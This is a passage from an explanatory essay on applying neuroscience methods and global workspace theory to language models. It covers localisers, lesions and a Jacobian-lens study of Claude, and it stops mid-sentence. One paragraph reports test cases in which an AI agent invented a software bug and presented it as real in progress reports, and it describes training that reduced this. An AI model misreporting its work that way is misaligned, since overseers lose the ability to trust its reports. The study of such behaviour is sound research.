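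When training on German resumed, the network reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than one that had never been trained on German. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a network that had started with English, so the advantage did not come merely from having learned an earlier language. Plantinga and colleagues then exchanged groups of layers between the networks. Replacing the lowest layers, which process sound before it is sorted into speech sounds, shrank the advantage the most. This result is causal evidence about where the network stores the trace of its early German, but for people that location is a hypothesis. Plantinga and colleagues say their results limit what a biological account has to explain but do not rule one out.

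### Finding and removing a language network

The brain areas that process language vary in position from person to person, so neuroscientists locate them in each person by their responses. A volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and lists of pronounceable nonwords, and researchers mark the places that respond more strongly to the sentences. This kind of contrast is called a localiser. Damage confined to the language areas can severely impair language while largely sparing arithmetic, general reasoning and the ability to work out what other people believe.

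In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same localiser to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve nonwords, and ranked its units by how reliably their activations were larger for sentences. The units were the output values of every layer, which came to 131,072 in one model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per layer. They took the top 1%, about 1,310 units in that model, as the candidate "language network".

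In ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the selected units by setting them to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random units. Removing the top 0.125%, roughly 164 units in the model above, reduced scores on three language tests with an effect size of 0.8, meaning the average drop was about four-fifths of the typical spread of the scores. For random units it was 0.1. Models asked to continue "The quick brown fox" still finished the familiar sentence after losing a random 1% of their units, but produced gibberish after losing the most language-selective 1%.

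These results match only half of the brain findings. The units matter for language, but if they were a counterpart of the human language areas, removing them should not destroy the model's other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it does, because a model that can't process the words of a question can't perform any task that depends on words. Their colleague Martin Schrimpf nevertheless compared the damaged models to stroke patients who lose language but keep their other abilities, in a news article by Peterse (2025). He added that his team had not tested whether the models' other abilities survived.

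The same method worked less well for abilities other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues used hard and easy arithmetic problems to look for units that support demanding reasoning. They used stories about false beliefs and outdated photographs to look for units that support reasoning about minds. Removing the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for reasoning about minds.

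The lesions themselves are also a problem. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out that setting a unit to zero can push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. Some units have unusually large activations, and removing them may damage everything a model does. If the localiser picks out these units, the model will fail at language whether or not they specialise in it. Random units are a poor control because a random sample will contain few units with such large activations. A better control would remove units with equally large activations that respond to sentences and nonwords alike.

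Other researchers have used localisers to study grammar. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 units linked to grammatical categories, 1.1% of those examined. Disabling them changed the category of the next predicted word in 41.2% of cases, against 3.6% for random units. The units therefore influence grammar, though a different category is not always a mistake, since "the dog" can be followed by a verb or an adverb. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied a localiser, a method borrowed from neuroscience, to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven language models. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb, share units in these models.

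Studies disagree on whether the selected units respond as the brain does. Human language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to sentences made of invented words, and least to scrambled invented words. AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar order in their models, but *TopoLM* (2024) found that the language-selective units of a standard transformer did not reproduce the human pattern. *TopoLM* counted every unit that was significantly selective, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues took only the top 1%, so the different cut-offs may explain some of the disagreement.

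### Do the most selective units matter most?

Researchers who use a localiser to find important units assume that the units most selective for something are the ones that matter for it. Neuroscientists had practical reasons to think this way, because for decades they could record only a few cells at a time, and cells with clear preferences, such as those that respond to edges at one angle, were the easiest to describe.

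Ari Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption in networks that classify images. They scored each unit's selectivity as

(average activation for its preferred class − average for all other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) describes experiments that measured how selective each unit was for a single class, then removed units and measured the loss of accuracy. A unit whose average activation is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selectivity had little relation to importance, and units with no clear preference were as likely to be critical as units with an obvious one.

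One reply was that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because a unit that detects cats might be essential for cats but irrelevant to other classes, so removing it would barely change the total. Researchers who measured the largest loss in accuracy for any single class found that it was related to selectivity, but Barrett and colleagues describe the relationship as weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, while many others were unimportant. The total size of a unit's weights was a better guide to its importance. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviewed further studies and concluded that strong selectivity in single units can even accompany worse performance.

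The language-model lesions are compatible with this conclusion. AlKhamissi and colleagues removed the most selective units as a group, and a group can matter even if selectivity is a poor predictor of each unit's importance. But their results don't show that the group matters because its units are selective. Researchers who want to find important units can instead estimate importance directly.

### Choosing units by their effect

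Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, took this approach in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored every unit in the blocks that process each position separately:

score = (activation on the first problem − activation on the second) × (slope of the output with respect to that activation)

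A unit whose activation differs by 0.8 between the problems but whose slope is 0.01 scores 0.008. A unit whose activation differs by only 0.2 but whose slope is 0.5 scores 0.1, so it matters more to the answer even though it is less selective.

Han and colleagues applied the method to 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they took the top 0.1% of units. Pairs of tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of these units, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. When a program grouped the tasks using only their shared units, the groups largely matched the four domains.

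They then took the important units for one task, replaced their activations with values from the alternative problems, and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task:

| Domain of the removed units | Average loss on other tasks in the same domain | Average loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
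| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall averages were 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning strongly influences the within-domain average because it accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks, and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally lowers that average to about 19%. The separation between within-domain and cross-domain figures is still clear in every domain, although the absolute difference is smallest for social reasoning.

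The first row of the table shows a separation between language and reasoning that AlKhamissi and colleagues did not find. Models that lost their language units made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, much as some patients with brain damage do. A gentler kind of lesion does not adequately explain the discrepancy, because Han and colleagues report similar results when they set the units to zero. But they also removed a smaller share of units, chose them by estimated effect, and took them from inside the layers, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues removed parts of the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer. Any of these choices could have contributed to the different results.

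Han and colleagues also tested whether the four groups just reflect vocabulary, since social problems mention people and physical problems mention objects. They ran the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that can represent such words but performs no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so vocabulary alone is a less likely explanation for the result in the larger models.

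Han and colleagues conclude that the models have "the same modular organization" as the human brain. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that tasks which share a brain network also tend to share units in a model. Even that claim depends partly on assumption, because many of the tasks had never been tested in a scanner and were assigned to a brain network based on the network's general description. The layout also differs, since units for all four domains are mixed together in the same middle and late layers of the models, while the brain networks occupy different regions.

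Han and colleagues suggest that modules appear because separate units keep different computations from interfering. They compare this with the evolution of wings in both bats and birds. The comparison supports their view that some designs are generally useful and can arise without the brain's need to save energy, although bat and bird wings have very different structures.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports a partly similar division in multilingual models. Removing a shared core of weights disrupted every language, while removing weights important to one language did smaller and more selective damage.

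### Testing the methods themselves

All these experiments assume that lesions and localisers reveal how a system works. One way to test that assumption is to use them on a system that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated a chip from early home computers, ran three video games on it and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped one game and left the others running. By the usual logic of lesions, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might be called a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though it is a switch that does the same simple job in every program.

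Han and colleagues reduce this risk, but don't remove it, by checking whether units chosen for one task also matter for related tasks. Units needed for all arithmetic problems might perform arithmetic, or they might do something simpler, such as preparing a number for output.

Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial networks. Researchers would apply a tool to a network, use the result to form a hypothesis about how the network works, and then test that hypothesis with further interventions. If the predictions fail, the tool has produced only a plausible story. Researchers studying a brain can often blame such a failure on chemical signals or regions they did not record, but they can't do this with a network, where they can measure everything.

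Lindsay prefers networks to a microprocessor partly because networks have more in common with brains, including many simple parts that work in parallel and learn from experience. She also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it. But researchers then can't check a hypothesis against a known design, as they can with the chip, so a hypothesis can pass several tests and still be wrong.

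Testing neuroscience tools on artificial networks doesn't require the networks to work like brains. Lindsay compares it to using one method on two species, which may reveal that the animals solve a problem differently. But the data from a network must have the properties that the tool assumes. A tool's success on a network is therefore some reason to trust it on brains, but doesn't guarantee that it will work there.

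*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a weakness similar to one known from brain imaging. In a well-known demonstration, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently active spots in its brain. They had tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance. According to the paper, several methods for explaining networks produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

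If a researcher tests 131,072 units in a language model and accepts any result with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 6,550 units will pass even if none of them distinguishes sentences from nonwords. Statistical corrections address this problem, and AlKhamissi and colleagues used one when they measured how selectivity varied across layers. But a correction doesn't help when a localiser ranks units and selects the top 1%, because this method returns 1,310 units from any network of that size, including one that has learned nothing.

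A correction also does not help when the difference is real but uninteresting. Nonwords usually break into rarer tokens than ordinary words do, and this may produce different activations even in an untrained network. Running the localiser on a network with random weights would show how much of the selectivity comes from the input and the network's design, and how much comes from learning language. A convincing study needs both this control and a second one, removing random units from a trained model, which tests whether the chosen units matter more than others.

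Even with good controls, the result can depend on how researchers measure a unit's importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for units specific to Chinese and to English in 17 models, using a score that multiplied activations by slopes. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English units had no clear selective effect in 12 of the 17. With a different measure of importance, the asymmetry between the languages reversed. The only finding that held both when the test sentences were resampled and when the measure changed was that most models contain some language-specific structure.

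## Testing a theory of conscious access inside a language model

Researchers have borrowed a theory from neuroscience as well as methods such as localisers and lesions. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the human brain, to design tests for Anthropic's Claude models (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Whether a model's activations contain a small part that the model can put into words, as human brains seem to, belongs to the neutral analogy. The theory turns this question into several predictions, each of which can fail separately.

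### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988. He proposed that many specialised processors in the brain work at the same time, mostly without awareness, on tasks such as seeing, parsing sentences and keeping balance. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other processors. Someone walking to a shop corrects their balance without noticing. If they see that the shop is closed, they can say so, remember it and choose another shop, because many processors can use the information at once. The workspace holds little information at a time, so different pieces compete to enter it.

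Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed how neurons might do this. They suggested that neurons with long axons, most common in the prefrontal cortex and a few other areas, connect distant parts of the brain and keep a selected piece of information active. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes ignition, the main sign that something has entered the workspace. About a quarter of a second after a visible stimulus, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself and spreads widely, whereas activity from a stimulus too weak to notice soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either outcome on different trials.

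The commentary contains three reviews that Anthropic invited. The first is by Dehaene and Naccache. The second is by Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. The third is by Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of language models.

Nothing in a transformer's design requires a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one would still be useful, because an early layer could write an intermediate result to the residual stream once, in a common format, and many later parts of the model could use it. They took five properties of conscious information and turned each into a prediction:

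| Property | In people | Prediction for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | People can put conscious information into words | Changing certain activations changes what the model reports |
| Directed control | People can hold an idea in mind on request | Instructions change which concepts are active |
| Internal reasoning | Conscious information supplies the steps of deliberate reasoning | Changing an unspoken step changes the answer |
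| Flexible reuse | The same information can serve many tasks | One change has the appropriate effect on many different questions |
| Selectivity | Routine processing needs no awareness | Routine tasks survive the same changes |

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for activations with the first property and then tested whether the same activations had the other four. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much a small change in an activation would alter what the model says, both immediately and later in the text. It works in four steps:

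1. Run the model on a text and record the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number in h would change the residual stream after the last layer, at that position and at every later position t′. The table of these slopes is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

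4. To read a new activation, multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to score tokens, and softmax converts the scores into positive values that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest values are the words the activation generally makes the model more likely to say.

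Averaging across texts separates a direction's general tendency to promote a word from effects that depend on one text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 in three texts. The average is 0.6, so the lens associates this direction with "spider". A direction that changes the score by 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2 averages only 0.1, although its effect on any one text can be large. An average can mislead when one text accounts for all of it, since effects of 1.8, 0 and 0 also average 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried medians, which would give 0 in that case, and the lens performed about as well.

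Each token has its own direction in the residual stream at each layer, called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce practically any activation. The J-space therefore includes only mixtures of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any activation can be split into a J-space component, which is the closest such mixture, and a remainder. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-space component never accounted for more than about 10% of the variance in activations.

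### Report and directed control

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some success in the report test is expected by design, because the lens is meant to find activations that lead to words. They told the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the word ranked high in the lens. They then swapped the J-lens vectors for soccer and rugby by measuring how much of each vector an activation contained and exchanging the two amounts. An activation with 3 parts soccer and 0.5 parts rugby would end up with 0.5 parts soccer and 3 parts rugby, with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

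A more demanding test split each concept's vector into its J-space component and the remainder, and compared their effects. Gurnee and colleagues made these vectors without using the lens, by recording the model's activation after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the vectors' variance. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space component, 5% when they swapped the remainder, and 88% when they swapped the J-lens vectors. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

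Most of what the activations encode about rugby therefore contributes little to naming it. But the gap between 59% and 5% is partly a result of the method, since the lens selects directions that make a word likelier and the test measures whether a word becomes likelier. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Following a procedure from earlier research on introspection, Gurnee and colleagues told the model in a user message that someone might have planted a thought in it, and added the vector for a concept such as "lightning" to the activations for that message. The model named the planted concept in most trials. In the lightning example, it produced the word only at the point in its reply where the report belonged, so the vector did not simply make the model say the word regardless of context.

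To test directed control, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

Without any instruction, the target concept almost never appeared. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, and in a smaller share when it was told to ignore it. Similarly, telling people not to think of a white bear makes them think of one more often. But mentioning a concept in the prompt, with no instruction, could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it, so some of the apparent control may be a lingering effect of the word itself. That effect can't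 fully explain the difference between "think about" and "ignore", because both instructions name the concept.

A question can also bring a concept into the J-space without naming it. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech. When asked to predict the word, it chose an adjective, so it must have used some grammatical information, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when it was asked for the part of speech.

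### Reasoning and reuse

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal without naming it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for spider and ant, the answer changed from 8 to 6. A similar swap affected planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was active as the planned rhyme, and the model ended the next line with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

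Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate step produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the vector for "spider" might already contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, as expected if the model uses "spider" to compute "8".

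To check again whether the J-space had a special role, they built vectors for the intermediate steps without using the lens. Swapping the J-space component of these vectors changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, so the remainder mattered more here than in the report test. But when they held the J-space fixed, the success rate of swapping the remainder fell to 6%, which suggests that later layers had been using the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

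To test flexible reuse, the researchers applied the same swap to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly active in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them. Not knowing which makes the theory harder to test, because a failed swap may be evidence against the lens rather than the workspace.

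### What continues without the J-space

The selectivity test used a passage in Spanish that never mentioned the language. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for Spanish and French throughout the question that followed. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the reports and inferences in almost every trial and left the continuations largely unaffected.

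The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, so only the swaps showed which tasks depended on it. In a similar experiment with line lengths, the model broke lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked how many characters a line had, and it answered 46. A swap that replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

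Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers, leaving in place the words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it could read intermediate results from the text.

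These results broadly fit the distinction between flexible and automatic processing, but the type of answer may also matter. The model's performance on multiple-choice questions about facts survived the ablation, while its performance on TriviaQA, whose factual questions come without options, did not. Choosing between given answers may be easier for a damaged model than producing one. That difference can't explain the Spanish experiment, in which the model continued to produce text normally.

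A deeper problem is deciding which tasks count as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a language model if it doesn't need the J-space. The prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition. To test it, researchers would have to classify the tasks beforehand, for example by whether people can do them without awareness. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether an arbitrary task will use the J-space.

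The workspace account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with what it is disposed to say, changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change its behaviour even when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to produce reflections that applied ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In cases where an AI agent had invented a software bug, they scored the model's progress reports from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25.

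This is good evidence that those vectors carried the effect of the training. It is weaker evidence for a workspace because, as Nanda points out in his review, various theories of how language models work could have led to the experiment.

### Tests from research on human awareness

Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with the Anthropic team in late May and early June 2026, and proposed tests that psychologists use to study awareness in people. Some of the results came in before the paper was published. These results deserve extra weight because Dehaene and Naccache had said what to look for before seeing them, although the researchers still had to decide what would count as the same test in a language model.

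**Ignition.** Dehaene and Naccache suggested presenting a stimulus at different strengths and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly. Gurnee and colleagues instead mixed the input vectors for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They tested 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and compared each resulting activation with the activations for the two countries alone. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture, so an input that was 30% France and 70% China might produce an activation about 30% of the way from China's to France's. From about 38% of the way through the model, close to where meaningful words first appear in the lens, the activation was usually near that of one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the mixture changed.

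The result resembles one part of ignition, the all-or-none choice, but it doesn't show the self-sustaining activity that follows in the brain. It also differs from the human finding that the same stimulus can have different effects on different trials, because the variation here came from using different sentences. Sharp boundaries may not require a workspace either. Gurnee and colleagues cite Janiak and colleagues, who found similar boundaries in the middle layers of language models by gradually changing one input into another. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed matches ignition in the brain.

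Psychologists sometimes ask people either to give a response that comes to mind automatically or to avoid it, because avoiding it requires deliberate control. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. They then removed the J-lens vector for France. Removing it from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers barely affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid the word about five times as often. This is one of the more informative results in the series because the model needed the early J-space to avoid the word but not to say it. That difference is more surprising than the need itself, since any system needs some information about a word to avoid it.

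People can learn to associate a tone with a puff of air without noticing the connection if the two overlap. In trace conditioning, a second or two separates them, and people need to be aware of the connection to learn it. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determined the last, with a varying number of words in between. For example, "violin" might always lead to "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's predictions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

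Even if this result holds up, the explanation may differ from the human one. Global workspace theory predicts that people need awareness to keep the first stimulus active during the gap. A transformer can instead retrieve "violin" from the earlier text, so the ablation may disrupt that retrieval or how the model uses what it retrieves.

**Competition and errors.** Dehaene and Naccache expected two demanding tasks to interfere with each other if they shared a limited workspace. The model could keep two concepts active at once, but it did moderately worse at multi-step arithmetic when it also had to hold a concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache also proposed looking for signs that the model monitors its errors. Gurnee and colleagues report that after an instruction not to think about something, "damn" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials in the finished model, compared with 17% in the version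 before training as an assistant. Words such as "failed" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before that training. But the instruction may have triggered these words whether or not the model failed, and Gurnee and colleagues call their interpretation speculative.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed the local–global test but give no result for it. People hear sequences such as AAAAB until they come to expect the odd last sound. Predicting that sound requires knowledge of the whole sequence, which in people seems to depend on consciousness, while predicting another A from the previous sounds does not require this knowledge.

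### Where the analogy fails

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has every part of the workspace the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace broadcasts through loops of connections. A transformer has no loops within a single run, but it can imitate one by using a separate layer for each cycle, up to as many cycles as it has layers. To continue for longer, it must output a token and take it back as input, and a token carries much less information than the activations that produced it.

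Human working memory holds only a few items and loses them within seconds, whereas a language model's attention can retrieve internal representations from any earlier position in the text without loss. The model therefore has less need to keep information in a workspace.

Even the comparison of capacity with human working memory is uncertain. About 25 J-lens vectors are usually active at once, far more than the three or four items in most estimates of human working memory, but many of these vectors can belong to one idea. For example, after reading "shark" in a list, the model also had "whale", "ocean" and "submarine" active. When the listed words were unrelated, about six of them were active at a time across all the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, so the true number of active concepts may be higher.

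Dehaene and Naccache add that their theory predicts specialised workspace neurons, while the J-space consists of directions across units that also carry other information. They think this difference matters for neuroscience but is largely irrelevant to whether a machine can have a workspace. Their view is reasonable if "workspace" refers only to a function, but a claim that the brain and the model share a mechanism depends on which differences the description leaves out.

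### A set of representations or a workspace

Butlin and colleagues distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can lead people to confuse. The weakest is that a model has some representations available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes. This would require specialised modules, a limited workspace that connects them and broadcasts to them all, and selection of new contents that depends on what the workspace already holds.

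Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. For example, representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for writing might both appear in the J-space but work through separate mechanisms and hardly affect each other. The steps of a calculation do influence later steps, but nobody has yet explained what determines whether a representation enters the J-space.

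Their third claim depends on modules and broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues looked for broadcast in the model's weights and found that the blocks of units in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also found a small group of attention components that copied J-space content between positions. Removing this group cut the rate at which the model reported planted concepts from 54% to 9%. It changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they removed random components.

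This shows that some parts of the model specialise in moving J-space content. But Butlin and colleagues point out that the lens is likely to find influential vectors because it selects them by their effect on the output. Each vector could be influential through a different route. Without clear modules, there is also no definite set of recipients, so it is hard to say what "global" broadcast would mean. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but they think the structure in Claude differs in important ways from the traditional one. They add that the traditional picture may be too tidy even for the human brain.

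The disagreement is partly about definition. Gurnee and colleagues' functional claims could have failed if, for example, the Spanish passage had continued in French or the remainder had worked as well as the J-space component. It is less clear what result would have shown that Claude has no global workspace, since its lack of modules and loops did not. A loose enough definition of a global workspace would also cover ordinary computer programs, which store results in shared memory where many routines can use them.

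### Would other theories predict the same results?

Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the version of the theory under test, see this as convergence, since something like a workspace appeared in Claude during training without anyone designing it. They suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution for systems that have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse results and report on their own processing.

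Nanda reaches a largely similar account without starting from the brain. To answer "(3 + 4) × 2" in a single run, a model has to represent 7 somewhere in the residual stream. If many parts of the model produce and use the same concept, representing it in a consistent direction is efficient. A concept that only one part of the model uses may not need this shared format. Nanda calls the result a working memory, and had suspected one existed before he read the paper.

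This account predicts that intermediate steps can be swapped successfully, that one vector can be reused across many questions, and that some routine tasks bypass the shared format. These results are likely even if global workspace theory is wrong about language models, so they can't raise its probability much. Directed control is more informative, because Nanda was surprised that instructions to think about a concept worked and has no good explanation for it. A working memory alone also doesn't obviously explain the difference between naming and avoiding a word.

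Convergence and working memory are compatible explanations of function, but neither would show that brains and language models store, select or broadcast results by the same steps. Nanda declines to judge whether the comparison with the brain is right. He thinks the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions but warns that "it's easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis". His warning applies more to features of the J-space that the researchers matched with the theory after finding them than to the tests that Dehaene and Naccache proposed beforehand.

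The experiments don't settle whether Claude has experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to be in a given state. Gurnee and colleagues studied only access. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that anything will remain to explain once scientists understand access in enough detail, while Butlin and colleagues are highly uncertain about experience in language models. Claude's own descriptions can't decide the matter, because ablating part of the J-space made Claude use more mechanical language not only for its "stream of consciousness" but also for how a person waiting for bad news would feel.

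### Testing another model

Nanda and two colleagues, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built their own Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with publicly available weights. They averaged over 25 texts instead of 1,000, having seen in Gurnee and colleagues' results that even ten worked nearly as well. Nanda concludes that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results varied:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
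|---|---|
| Swapping the concept to be reported | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Dividing the layers into bands | Similar bands, but less distinct |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared across languages | Replicated, both for reading and for swapping |
| Text with typing errors | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
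| Planning a rhyme | Failed to replicate |
| Arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

The last three rows matter most, because Nanda had found the experiments on unspoken steps the most convincing part of the original evidence. For the factual questions, he suspects that his examples were too easy. The vectors for France and Paris may be so closely related that swapping one partly swaps the other, an alternative that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude. For rhyme and arithmetic, he suggests that his team may have made mistakes in the experiments or that the model may not be capable enough. Until someone tests these explanations, the evidence that the J-space carries steps of reasoning comes mainly from Claude.

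Others can now run such tests. *JLence*, a software project, rebuilds the lens from its published description for four small Qwen and Gemma models, and *jspace lenses* provides ready-made lenses for five models with public weights. Repeating the comparisons between the J-space component and the remainder would give useful evidence about whether these models have a workspace. A working lens isn't enough by itself, since one can be calculated for any transformer.

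Nanda's team also found that four Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary tended to appear in the lens after ambiguous sentences, a pattern the original study had not looked for. Each token expresses a whole phrase, such as "what does it mean". One of the ambiguous sentences was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", which the model normally recognised as a pun. When the researchers steered the activations away from the four tokens, the model sometimes praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. The results are preliminary, and steering may have damaged the model's processing in some other way. But the team had used the lens to form a specific new hypothesis about how the model handles ambiguity, which they could test whether or not the J-space resembles anything in the brain.

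## Matching network activity to brain recordings

The tests of global workspace theory compared a language model and the brain by their effects, such as what each can report. Many neuroscientists instead compare activity, by giving a person and a network the same sentences or pictures and checking how well the network's activations predict the person's brain recordings.

### How an encoding model works

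Suppose a volunteer reads 384 sentences in an fMRI scanner. The scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow it by several seconds, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. This gives the researcher 384 numbers for each voxel, one per sentence. The researcher then runs the same sentences through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model from 2019, and records 1,600 activations per sentence at one layer. An encoding model predicts each voxel's response to a sentence as a weighted sum of that sentence's activations, the same kind of linear mapping that Cao and Yamins use to relate a network to a brain.

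With 1,600 weights and only 384 sentences, the regression could reproduce all 384 responses exactly, noise included, and still fail on the next sentence. Most researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

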